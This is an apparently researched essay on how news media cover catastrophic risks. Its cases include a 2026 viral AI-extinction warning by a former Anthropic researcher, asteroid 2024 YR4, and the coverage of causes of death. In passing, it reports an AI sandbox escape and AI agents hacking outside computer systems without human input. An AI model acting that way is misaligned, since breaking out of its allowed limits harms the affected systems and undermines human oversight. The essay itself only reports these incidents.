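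The signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI, in case the world ever needs them, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask anyone to stop, and the companies did not object. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes a statement from OpenAI saying that it hoped to contribute to the work. Reporters therefore had an impressive list of names, a conditional request and nobody to quote against it. The business and technology press covered the letter, but the reaction was much smaller than the one that came six weeks later.

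### The week of 8 September 2026

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, 27-year-old Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after roughly four months. He had spent about three years in AI research, starting at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive on the resignation the same day. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* points out that the news therefore had coverage in a major newspaper from the start.

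Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on getting AI to act as people intend. He supported Coxon on X that same evening, about 83 minutes after Coxon's post, based on the posting times encoded in the two posts' ID numbers. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance above 10% within a decade, and added that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". According to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, Anthropic safety researcher Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees were generally more worried.

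Coxon's post had nearly 76 million views by the next morning. On Wednesday PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) covered the story for a general audience. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. On the BBC's Newsnight, Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US Commerce Department, joined OpenAI's board the same day. He wrote that if companies build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die.

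Politicians reacted within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, called senators to a briefing the following week. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". By Thursday evening, the post had passed 150 million views.

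Television networks interviewed Coxon himself. On Thursday, CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) carried an interview in which he said that AI was safe for people to use today but could threaten humanity as it grew more powerful. He told Bret Baier of Fox that there was "hard proof that we don't know how to control" AI systems, and Ari Melber of MS NOW that it could be "lights out" for humanity. Technology reporters soon wrote about the interviews themselves, as in Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*.

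On Monday 14 September, the Fox News column *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post* (2026) described "a tidal wave of media coverage" set off by one post from "a guy no one's ever heard of". It also reported that President Trump said he had no concerns about AI when asked. That evening, ABC and NBC led their newscasts with the danger from AI. Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, called it the consensus top story and preferred CBS's more sceptical treatment. Bonilla writes for NewsBusters, a conservative site whose purpose is to criticise the mainstream press, but it is easy to check which story led each newscast.

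Two days later another former researcher, Bilal Chughtai, previously at Google DeepMind, was in the news for saying that AI could kill us all. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were planning a joint body to assess the risks of advanced models. The French news digest Yaktu lists 150 sources from 66 media outlets for its item on these events, *Les géants de l'IA veulent créer leur propre organe de supervision* (2026). On 19 September On the Media, American public radio's programme about journalism, devoted an episode to the "feverish debate", *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026).

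### Views and news coverage

Much of the writing about Coxon's post uses its view count to show how big the story was. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, and one person can add several. The count therefore doesn't support Lichtenberg's phrase "over 100 million accounts". It also doesn't show whether newspapers or broadcasters covered the subject, or whether users read past the first line.

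A proper comparison would count the articles and broadcasts in the two weeks after each warning, using the same outlets and search terms. No such count seems to exist. Simon's search of English-language news would be the natural starting point, but it ended in June 2026. The lead items on two national newscasts and the 66 outlets in the French digest show that the September story spread from technology reporting into general news, and from America to Europe. They don't show whether it received five times as much coverage as Hinton's departure or about the same. The New York Times had covered Hinton's warning, which helped to produce a month of headlines.

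| Warning | Who gave it | Main claim | Reported views |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Leike, joint head of an OpenAI safety team | OpenAI had put products ahead of safety | 6.1 million |
| February 2026 | Sharma, head of an Anthropic safety team | The world faces many linked crises, including AI | 1 million in two days; more than 7 million in another count |
| July 2026 | 1,134 employees on the first day | Governments should prepare ways to slow AI | No comparable figure |
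| September 2026 | Coxon, a researcher with four months at Anthropic | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | 150 million in two days |

The difference on X is too large for these problems to explain. Even with the higher figure for Sharma, Coxon's post had more than twenty times as many views.

### Why this one spread

An explanation for September has to identify something that was missing or weaker in the earlier cases. Leike's post and Coxon's were not very alike, though Lichtenberg calls them nearly identical and looks for the cause mostly in the circumstances. Leike accused one company of neglecting safety, while Coxon wrote that AI might kill everyone, gave a date, and attributed the belief to the people doing the work. Readers need no background to understand Coxon's claim, and his was the only one of the four warnings in the table to say plainly that people might die and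 by when.

The sandbox escape alone doesn't explain the growth in coverage well, because it also came before the July letter. But other incidents had followed. According to *Concerns over AI Corporations' Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*, a statement from the consumer group Public Citizen, Coxon pointed to recent cases in which AI systems got into outside computer systems. PBS linked its report to another headed "AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans". Reporters could cite these incidents alongside the prediction, and Hinton had none like them to point to in 2023. They probably made the warning more believable, and if so, some of the growth in coverage was a response to new evidence.

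Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger about data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Three trackers found that American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity prices. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. People who already resent an AI company over their power bills may be more willing to believe the worst about it.

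The dates fit this explanation for Leike and Hinton, who spoke before data centres were a political issue, and reasonably well for Sharma. The July letter is harder to explain, because most Americans already opposed data centres by then, yet over a thousand insiders still could not set off a national argument. Anger at the industry may also explain why senators joined in better than it explains why people shared the post, since senators can win votes over electricity prices, while X has users all over the world. Nobody has published evidence that people who were angry about data centres were more likely to share the post.

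Axios wrote that Hubinger's backing made the warning "vastly more explosive". Leike and Sharma had lacked such public support from a senior colleague still at the company. It is impossible to say how far the post would have spread without him, because he joined in after 83 minutes and most of the views came later. The July letter again shows that support from insiders, even the chief executive, is not enough. Unusually, Hubinger gave a numerical estimate of the danger and admitted that his employer had no plan. He did so weeks before Anthropic expected to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, so financial journalists had reason to care whatever they thought of superintelligence.

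A dispute among powerful people may well have kept the story going, but it cannot have started the surge, because the post had already passed 100 million views when most of the politicians spoke. Cruz and Sanders, who rarely agree, were both at odds with a president who had no concerns and a Pentagon that scoffed. By 14 September, evening news producers had a political dispute with well-known people on each side, and it is easier to fill a segment with that than with a probability.

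The week also resembled an availability cascade. Outlets reported how many views the post had, which gave more people a reason to look at it and raised the count further. Lichtenberg stresses that in Kuran and Sunstein's theory a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was more right than Sharma. Chance may also decide which claims spread widely. In an experiment that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, more than 14,000 people chose among 48 unknown songs on a website. The website put some of the participants into eight groups and showed them only their own group's downloads. Different songs became hits in different groups, although the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. If warnings spread the way songs do, Coxon's was good enough to succeed, but with different luck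 people might have ignored it that September.

Coxon's warning probably drew attention mainly because it was blunt and Hubinger quickly supported it. The hacking incidents and the public's mood probably also made people readier to listen, but one case is not enough to tell how much each factor contributed. Fame, which mattered so much when Hawking spoke, is the least likely explanation because Coxon was not famous.

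### The charge of excessive coverage

Many journalists thought that their colleagues were overreacting. The technology writer Karl Bode, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), accused the press of telling the public that software had become conscious and was about to kill everybody. Bode wrote that Coxon had offered "zero evidence" and had worked at Anthropic only briefly. He argued that the story helped the industry by making its products look more powerful than they are, making it easier to pass laws that protect the big companies, and distracting people from pollution, lost jobs and a government that no longer regulates. He thought it also let news organisations chase clicks without challenging anyone rich.

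In Prospect, Ball criticises reporters for assuming that the people who make the technology must know best, and says few asked where such beliefs come from. Being able to train a language model does not obviously make someone good at forecasting the end of civilisation. When Hinton endorsed the 10% estimate on Newsnight, the presenter Victoria Derbyshire answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate, and cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objected to how the news was constructing expertise.

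Critics with different outlooks also made the charge. In *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, the French media critic Prévost (2026) called the episode a journalistic failure that greatly pleased the industry. Bonilla, on the American right, suspected a media campaign to help AI companies capture their own regulators. Bode, on the left, has a similar suspicion. Freethink, looking at two years of coverage, had wanted reporters to explain who was giving the warnings and who paid them, and to mention the rationalist and effective altruist movements, which took up the subject early, and the billionaires who fund much of the work. The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru had gone further in 2024, arguing that people who promise a paradise from AI and people who fear extinction share much of their ideology.

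Some of this criticism misses Coxon's claim. His warning did not depend on software being conscious, and he told CBS that today's AI was safe to use. Bode is right that some coverage blurred the line between present and future systems, but he does the same when he calls the fear "documentably false", since no document can show what a future system will do. His view that the industry exaggerates what its software can do has become harder to defend since AI found the PHP flaws in October.

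The suggestion that the warning was marketing is also weak in Coxon's case. He had given up his shares, so he had nothing to gain from a higher share price, at least at Anthropic. ContentGrip notes that this does not prove his argument but makes a simple attack on his motives harder. Hubinger still worked for the company, and observers disagreed over whether he had blundered or was using fear as marketing. But a company preparing to sell shares would be unlikely to advertise that it might help kill its customers and had no plan to prevent it. Hubinger's view was also not new, as Hinton, Elon Musk and Amodei had been giving similar odds for some time.

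The warnings made claims about Anthropic and about the risk of extinction, and the best reply to Ball is that insiders are good witnesses to the first. Outsiders can learn whether Anthropic has a plan for controlling superintelligence, and what its staff believe about the danger, only from documents or from people who have worked there. Three current employees publicly supported what Coxon said. The chance of extinction within ten years is a judgement about an event with no precedent. Insiders may have seen unreleased models, which helps, but nobody has a record of successful forecasts. Reporters who gave both kinds of claim the same authority made the mistake Ball describes, but ignoring both would have meant missing a story about one of the most valuable companies in the world.

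Axios tried to explain why a 10% chance of doom means something different inside a laboratory than it does to the public. People in the laboratory may use the figure to express enormous uncertainty, but the public hears it as it would hear Boeing's head of safety give the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. A careful article would have told readers how Hubinger arrived at his figure, or that he had not said. Linehan (2026) complained in the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the coverage left people uncomfortably short of answers.

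Whether the warnings got too much coverage depends almost entirely on how likely the catastrophe is. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people within ten years amounts to an average of 80 million deaths a year, more than the roughly 60 million people who now die annually of all causes. On that estimate, two weeks of headlines was very little. A one-in-a-million chance amounts to 800 deaths a year, and an editor who accepted that estimate would have been justified in leading with almost anything else. Bode and Hubinger could agree on how newspapers should divide their space and still disagree completely about whether the September coverage was excessive.

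### October and November

There are signs that the alarm faded, as Anthony Downs would have expected. On 24 September, 16 days after the post, Bode was already writing about the "tail end" of the news cycle. Much of the later writing, including Linehan's column and Ball's essay of 7 October, was about the coverage rather than AI. Coxon was still giving interviews, but in one on Fox that Bode quotes, he discussed whether President Trump could make a good deal with China. In the second half of October, the emergency over PHP gave reporters who cover AI another, more immediate danger to write about.

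AI takeover stayed in the news because people kept doing things that reporters could cover. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued five AI developers in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit cited the companies' own leaders on the threat to humanity, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). Six days later, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", just before the company's first sale of shares. The Next Web covered it in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). Governments were also taking action, which makes news too.

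Without a monthly count, nobody can say how far coverage fell or whether it settled above its level in August. It seems likely that the peak lasted two or three weeks and that a fair amount of attention remained. That would match the start of the decline Downs described, but not his explanation for it. He thought people lose interest once they learn what they would have to give up to solve a problem, and in this case few had been told. The argument in September was mostly about whether the danger was real. Two months is also too short to tell a fading issue from a pause between events. Nuclear war could have been taken for a fading issue in 1979, but attention to it later returned.

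### What polls can and cannot show

Long before Coxon resigned, many Americans told pollsters that they feared AI. In April 2023, before Hinton left Google, 46% of adults in a YouGov survey were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. The figure was about the same, 43%, in mid-2025, after two years of warnings that included the wave of 2023. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac poll found 73% somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026).

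The 30-point difference between the two polls may not reflect a real rise, because they asked different questions. One asked about a threat to human survival and the other about the end of the human race, which is a worse prospect because people can survive a threat. Quinnipiac interviews people by telephone while YouGov uses an online panel, and people are more likely to click "not sure" than to say it to an interviewer.

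Two polls from 2023 suggest how much the wording matters. In May, 61% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten the future of humanity. A few weeks earlier, 46% had told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Hinton's resignation between the two surveys may explain some of the difference. Still, if a softer question can add around 15 points, it could account for half of the apparent rise in concern by September 2026. The other half is large enough that some real increase seems probable. Separating the effect of the surge in coverage from that of a year of hacking incidents and rapid progress in AI would require a poll that asked the same question in August and again in October.

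In AP-NORC's October poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of adults, including majorities in both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. People can hold the first view because they fear for their jobs or dislike a nearby data centre, so the poll does not measure how many expect an AI takeover.

None of these questions required people to choose between AI and other problems. Somebody who is "somewhat concerned" about human survival when a pollster brings it up may still name prices, healthcare or immigration when asked what matters most. Similarly, in the early 1980s most Americans seldom worried about nuclear war, even though many thought one could well happen in their lifetimes. Stone and McCombs estimated that a subject needs months of news coverage to become one of the public's leading concerns. September's intense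 coverage lasted a few weeks, so a large change in how the public ranks AI among its concerns would be surprising, however many people had seen the post.

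## Which explanations fit the cases

An explanation of why the press neglects some risks must also fit the cases where it covers a risk heavily. Such explanations are hard to test on war, disease and AI, because experts disagree about the size of most of the dangers and many of the biggest stories had victims. It is easier to test them on an asteroid that got weeks of headlines in early 2025 although it had harmed nobody, and on newspaper coverage of ordinary causes of death, where nobody doubts the evidence.

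### An asteroid with no victims

A telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city, and the first calculations gave it about a 0.05% chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, reports that the chance passed 1% on 27 January, and that within three days NASA had alerted other American agencies and the UN had told its member states. The review also reports that the estimate reached 1.9% in early February and peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. That was the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to its *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). The estimate fell to 1.5% the next day and was 0.001% by 25 February, according to the European Space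 Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025).

The chance rose because astronomers were learning more, not because the asteroid had changed course. They know where an asteroid will be only to within a certain range. If every position in that range is equally likely, the chance of a hit is roughly

p = d / L,

where d is Earth's diameter, about 12,700 km, and L is the length of the range. With a range of 1.27 million km, the chance is 1%. If new observations shorten the range to 420,000 km and Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3%. One more set of observations can then leave Earth outside the range, and the chance drops to almost nothing. Before the estimate collapsed, Scientific American told its readers that the asteroid would in all likelihood prove a false alarm, like Apophis, an asteroid whose odds of hitting Earth had peaked at 2.7% in 2004.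 A collision with the Moon remained possible for another year, with a chance of about 4%, until de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, calculated that the asteroid would miss it by more than 20,000 km.

Griffin writes in the Independent article *Why we should get used to being worried about asteroids* that press coverage grew as the odds of an impact rose, and that by February reporters were regularly calling the asteroid a city killer. Borzych counts more than 75 news reports in the four weeks after 29 January, but mentions well over 100 elsewhere in the review. NASA gathered these reports itself, so the true number was probably much larger, and no independent count appears to exist. Borzych thought most of the reports were accurate. In one exception, a newspaper redrew a map of places the asteroid might hit so that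 it crossed several extra countries, and smaller papers copied it. On 25 February, articles around the world reported that the danger had passed.

A risk can get heavy coverage without victims. Asteroid 2024 YR4 had no victims, no culprit and no quarrel among officials. It did have a name, a date, an official source and an estimated chance of impact that changed every few days, so reporters kept having new developments to cover. The odds were also exceptional, as Howells (2025) explained in *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?*, because it was the only one of more than 37,000 known near-Earth asteroids with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting.

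Asteroids that nobody has found yet were a greater danger all along. Astronomers compare the two risks with the Palermo scale,

P = log₁₀(p / fT),

where p is the chance that the known object hits, f is the yearly chance of an impact at least as powerful from any object, and T is the number of years until the possible hit. A score of zero means that the known object is as great a risk as all the others together over the same period. Griffin reports that 2024 YR4 never scored above zero, so even at its peak it did not exceed this background risk, which was hardly ever in the headlines. The kind of harm, the experts and the agencies were the same for both risks. The main difference was that one asteroid had a name and a date.

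### Heart disease, homicide and terrorism

Our World in Data compared deaths with news coverage for 15 causes that accounted for 76% of American deaths in 2023. It searched three outlets through Media Cloud and counted only articles that mentioned a cause several times. This excluded most obituaries and passing references, and often cut the number of articles by half or more. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths but got about 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism together got more than half. In the New York Times, heart disease got 2.8% of the coverage and cancer got 4.1%, the figure that Ara gave for heart disease. Homicide's share of the newspaper's coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times.

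The figure for terrorism exaggerates the mismatch. The researchers counted articles about terrorism anywhere in the world, according to Our World in Data's notes on the method, but only the 16 deaths in the United States. Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel in October of that year. Adding those deaths lowers the ratio from 18,000 to about 240, still far higher than the ratio for homicide.

The New York Times, the Washington Post, the Fox News website and a larger set of more than 200 American outlets all divided their coverage among causes of death in much the same way, so politics can't explain much of the mismatch between coverage and deaths. Secrecy and weak evidence can't explain much of it either, since the figures for heart disease are public and undisputed. Our World in Data attributes the mismatch mainly to a lack of novelty. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every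 day, so the headline would be the same each day, while each murder has its own victim and story. It also cites earlier research finding that changes in death rates account for a tiny fraction of the changes in coverage.

### Slovic's experiments

The American psychologist Paul Slovic argues instead that people respond weakly to large dangers because they feel less as the number of victims grows. If editors and readers react this way, a threat to billions could get less attention than one missing child.

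*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports experiments in which people gave about twice as much money to help one named girl in Mali as they gave after reading statistics about millions of hungry Africans. After learning about this inconsistency, people gave less to the girl but no more to the millions. *Compassion Fade* (Daniel Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) reports four studies in which feelings were strongest for a single child in need and began to weaken with only two, and donations also declined. Slovic and others found in 1997 that people valued saving a fixed number of lives less when more lives were at risk.

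Later attempts to replicate this work have mostly been unsuccessful. Maier and colleagues repeated the 2007 research and found no effect, according to *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. Their result suggests that identifying the victim explains at most 0.3% of the variation in what people give. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* reports mixed results for the 1997 work, including three attempts at the first study that found the opposite of numbing. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) found no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results in 2016 and found an average correlation of only 0.05.

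Even a large effect on donations would not show how editors choose stories. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* connects the two with an example. A photograph of Alan Kurdi, a drowned three-year-old, dominated the world's news in September 2015, but the drowning of 700 refugees the following May got much less coverage. This compares only two events, and by the second one reporters had been covering drownings for months, so boredom explains the difference equally well. In September 2026, a warning about the deaths of everyone on Earth led the evening news. Reporters may find a large danger easier to cover through one person's story, but a large number of potential victims doesn't keep a risk out of the news.

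### The cases side by side

The table compares ten cases with the seven explanations. "Yes" means an explanation predicts the coverage a case got, "No" means it predicts something else, and a question mark means the evidence is inconclusive. "Limited room" stands for carrying capacity, and "Judgement" stands for the idea that editors followed the strength of the evidence.

| Case and coverage | News values | Indexing | Limited room | Secrecy | Avoidance | Cascade | Judgement |
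|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war after 1963: fell | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | ? | Partly |
| Soviet false alarm, 1983: none | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bird flu experiments, 2011: little, then heavy | Yes | Yes | ? | No | No | ? | No |
| Ebola in the United States, 2014: heavy | Yes | Partly | ? | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| COVID-19 after February 2022: fell | Partly | ? | Yes | No | ? | ? | No |
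| Autonomous weapons, 2013–2025: bursts | Yes | No | ? | Partly | ? | Partly | Partly |
| AI-assisted biological weapons, 2025: modest | Yes | Yes | ? | Partly | ? | ? | Partly |
| AI takeover, September 2026: heavy | Yes | Partly | ? | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Asteroid 2024 YR4, 2025: heavy but brief | Yes | No | No | No | No | ? | Partly |
| Heart disease, 2023: little | Yes | ? | ? | No | ? | ? | No |

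These are rough judgements about a small number of cases, so adding up the columns would be a mistake. The cases are also not a random sample. People know about them because the press eventually covered them or a researcher chose to study them, so the most neglected risks are missing. Most of the evidence comes from American and British news organisations. A state broadcaster, or a newspaper in a country that has recently been through a war or an epidemic, might behave differently.

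### New events

News values fit nearly every case, which is a reason for suspicion, because the usual list is so long that almost any big story has one of them and almost any neglected risk lacks one. The explanation can be tested only if it specifies which values matter. The asteroid got coverage without victims or conflict, and the warning of September 2026 got coverage without a famous author.

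Every surge in the table began with a new event on a definite date. The expiry of New START also had a date, and the July 2026 letter had famous signatories, but neither got long coverage. Coverage seems to last when further events follow. If each event keeps a subject in the news for about a week, as the treaty's expiry did, a subject with two events a year, such as two rounds of UN talks, is in the news for two weeks out of 52, or about 4% of the time. The asteroid had at least seven new official estimates within a month, and the dispute over the bird flu experiments had a new development almost every month for half a year.

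The explanation also has to require that the events differ from one another, because heart disease kills people every day without leading the news. A risk that produced distinct, public events every week for months and still got little coverage would be strong evidence against the explanation. None of the cases here is a clear example of such a risk, but they were not chosen to test for one.

### Disagreement, competition and secrecy

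Indexing predicts coverage when officials disagree, and in these cases it explains why coverage continued better than why it began. Coverage did accompany disagreement in the bird flu dispute, in the argument over the origins of COVID-19, and in the debate over Coxon's warning once senators had joined it. But the asteroid was a big story even though NASA, ESA and an Italian group broadly agreed about it, with peak estimates of the chance of impact of 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%. Governments have also argued openly about autonomous weapons for more than a decade without getting steady coverage. A defender of the theory could reply that diplomats in Geneva are not powerful enough to count, but the theory is hard to test if its supporters can decide afterwards which officials matter.

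Officials also influenced coverage of the asteroid through their alerts. The odds of an impact were already public in January, but Borzych describes the rush of media enquiries as beginning at the end of the month, after the odds had passed 1%. NASA and an international warning network must send out alerts at that threshold, so a gradually rising number became a news event. The odds were also much higher by then, so the alerts don't fully explain the rush. No public agency has a similar threshold for AI takeover. AI companies' own risk levels are the nearest equivalent, and crossing one did prompt some coverage in 2025.

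The carrying-capacity theory predicts that a risk loses coverage when a war or an election fills the news. The best example is the fall in COVID-19 coverage after Russia invaded Ukraine. But elections can also draw attention to a risk. Candidates helped keep Ebola in the news in 2014, and an upcoming primary made the fake Biden call a national story. The asteroid became a major story in the first five weeks of a new American administration, even though reporters had plenty of other things to cover. The theory also doesn't predict which subject will lose coverage when space is short.

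Secrecy explains the silence about the Soviet false alarm and the long uncertainty over Sverdlovsk. It doesn't explain the surges, except that nobody can report a secret until it comes out. Many neglected dangers, such as the size of nuclear arsenals and deaths from resistant infections, were never secret. Astronomers publish their estimates even when most will prove to be false alarms. Richard Binzel, who devised the scale they use to describe such hazards to the public, told Griffin that criticism afterwards is "the price for honesty". Still, secrecy is easy to underestimate, because a table can include only the secrets that came out.

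### Readers who turn away

In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025, which surveyed people in 48 countries and territories, 40% said they sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29% in 2017. The most common reason was its effect on their mood. About a fifth of those who avoided the news said they could do nothing with the information, a reason that seems especially likely to apply to news about nuclear war or AI takeover.

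Avoiding the news in general is different from avoiding a particular danger, and frightening stories can draw large audiences, as The Day After did. In 2023, Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed thousands of experiments in which the website Upworthy had shown different readers different headlines for the same story. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the rate of clicks by 2.3%. Words expressing sadness also increased clicks, but words expressing fear slightly reduced them, which gives the avoidance explanation some support.

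Click data are limited evidence because they leave out people who have stopped reading the news. Even so, boredom fits the cases better than dread. Readers and reporters seem to tire of any subject that offers nothing new, even a frightening one, and return to it when something happens. Our World in Data similarly argues that outlets and readers reinforce each other's preference for unusual events over chronic problems. An editor who wanted more people to read about a neglected risk would therefore do better to look for new facts than to make the subject less alarming.

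### Why outlets make the same choices

Availability cascades explain how quickly some stories grow, but not what starts them or why the asteroid story ended so abruptly once the official estimate dropped. In September 2026, no institution could settle the argument about AI takeover with an official estimate, so repetition could have more effect.

Lichtenberg mentions a related idea, the information cascade, in which people sensibly copy others and stop relying on their own judgement. Suppose a story is equally likely to be worth covering or not, and each editor's own assessment is right two times in three. The first two editors think it is worthless and ignore it. A third thinks it is worth covering, but with two assessments against it and one in favour, the odds are still two to one against the story. The third editor therefore ignores it too, and a fourth learns nothing new from that decision.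 If editors follow their own assessment whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, the whole press ends up making the wrong choice one time in five.

Copying between outlets can therefore lead many of them to cover a story or all of them to ignore it. It may help to explain why outlets with opposite politics gave such similar coverage to causes of death, although they may simply have similar ideas about what counts as news. A researcher could test these explanations by looking at the order in which outlets took up a story. Copying should produce a delay followed by a rush of coverage, while outlets with similar ideas about news should make the same choice independently.

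### Specialist reporters and beats

Newsrooms assign many reporters to beats, which are subjects or institutions they cover regularly, such as the courts or the Pentagon. A risk that belongs to no beat may have no reporter following it between major events. For example, an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon might interest technology, health, science or defence reporters, but each could assume another desk would cover it.

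News organisations also have fewer specialists than they used to. The number of American newspapers with a weekly science section fell from 95 in 1989 to 19 in 2012, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Pew Research Center found that newspaper newsrooms lost more than half their staff between 2008 and 2020. A general reporter can cover an outbreak or a resignation, but it takes more time and knowledge to judge whether a safety test is informative or to notice that an arms control inspection has stopped.

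The placement of stories gives this explanation some support. OpenAI's 2025 warning about biological weapons ran mostly in the technology and business press, as did the July 2026 letter on slowing AI. The larger stories of September 2026 reached political reporters and the evening news. But those stories also had more dramatic facts, so their importance may have determined which reporters covered them, rather than the reverse. Technology reporters also depend on companies for access and information, which could affect the risks they notice.

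A shortage of specialist reporters can't be the whole explanation, because news outlets have long had health reporters and heart disease still gets little coverage. Researchers could test the effect of specialists by comparing an outlet's coverage before and after it appointed a reporter for nuclear weapons or AI safety. They would also need to compare the outlet with similar ones that made no appointment, because editors tend to appoint specialists when a subject is already attracting interest.

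### Telling judgement from neglect

Some gaps in coverage result from good editing. Editors hear many more warnings than they could investigate, and most of the predicted disasters never happen. In 2015, an editor who heard that AI might overpower humanity had a philosophical argument to go on, but no existing system could do that, and there was no reliable way to estimate the odds. It was reasonable to give the subject only an occasional article. Editors also had good reason to pass over PHP's flaws in 2024 and the claim about autonomous drones in Libya.

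Later events are a poor guide to whether an editor judged a risk well. A 3% estimate is accurate if about one in 33 asteroids given that estimate hits, so the asteroid's miss does not prove that the press exaggerated. Similarly, COVID-19 does not by itself prove that editors had been wrong to give pandemics so little space. A better argument that they were wrong is that three influenza pandemics had struck in the twentieth century and specialists expected another, both of which editors could have known at the time.

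If reporters decide what to cover by judging the evidence, coverage should also change when the evidence does. The asteroid and the PHP flaws roughly fit this pattern. The bird flu experiments don't, because coverage grew with the dispute over publication rather than with the danger. AI takeover fits poorly after 2023, because attention faded over the next two years while AI systems became more capable. Reporters could say, though, that the evidence on whether people would lose control of these systems had improved much less.

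An editor who thinks a claim is too weak to investigate should also think it too weak for a headline when a celebrity repeats it. Many news organisations reported Stephen Hawking's remark about AI in 2014 but little of the argument behind it, and scepticism about AI takeover doesn't explain that choice. Weak evidence also doesn't explain why unknown asteroids and antibiotic resistance get little coverage, because the evidence for both risks is strong. An editor could still say that there was nothing new to report, but that wouldn't be a judgement about how dangerous they are.

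Doubts about the evidence explain fairly well why AI takeover got little coverage before 2023, but they explain much less well why coverage rose and fell afterward. Interviews with editors would provide the most direct evidence. If editors looked into a risk and rejected the story, they should be able to say whom they called, what they found unconvincing and what would have changed their minds. If nobody remembers discussing it, neglect is the more likely explanation. Researchers have interviewed Finnish journalists about how COVID-19 lost its place in the news, and similar interviews could cover AI takeover stories that editors turned down between 2023 and 2026.

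## What press attention does to policy

Neglect by the press matters most if coverage changes what governments do. As with public opinion, a correlation between coverage and policy doesn't show that one caused the other, since reporters and officials both respond to serious dangers. Politicians also tell reporters about problems they already intend to tackle. To find out whether coverage affects policy, researchers need something that changes the amount of coverage without changing the danger.

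### Disasters during the Olympics

*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) uses competing news to study how press coverage affects American disaster aid. It opens with two storms in India. The first killed 250 people, American television covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released American aid. The second killed 278 people in May 1999, on the day that a 15-year-old shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting but not the storm, whose victims got no American aid.

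To find out whether this was a general pattern, the two economists collected data on 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. For each one they recorded whether the American networks' evening news mentioned it and whether the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, a US government agency, sent relief. The networks covered about 10% of the disasters, and the agency helped in 19%.

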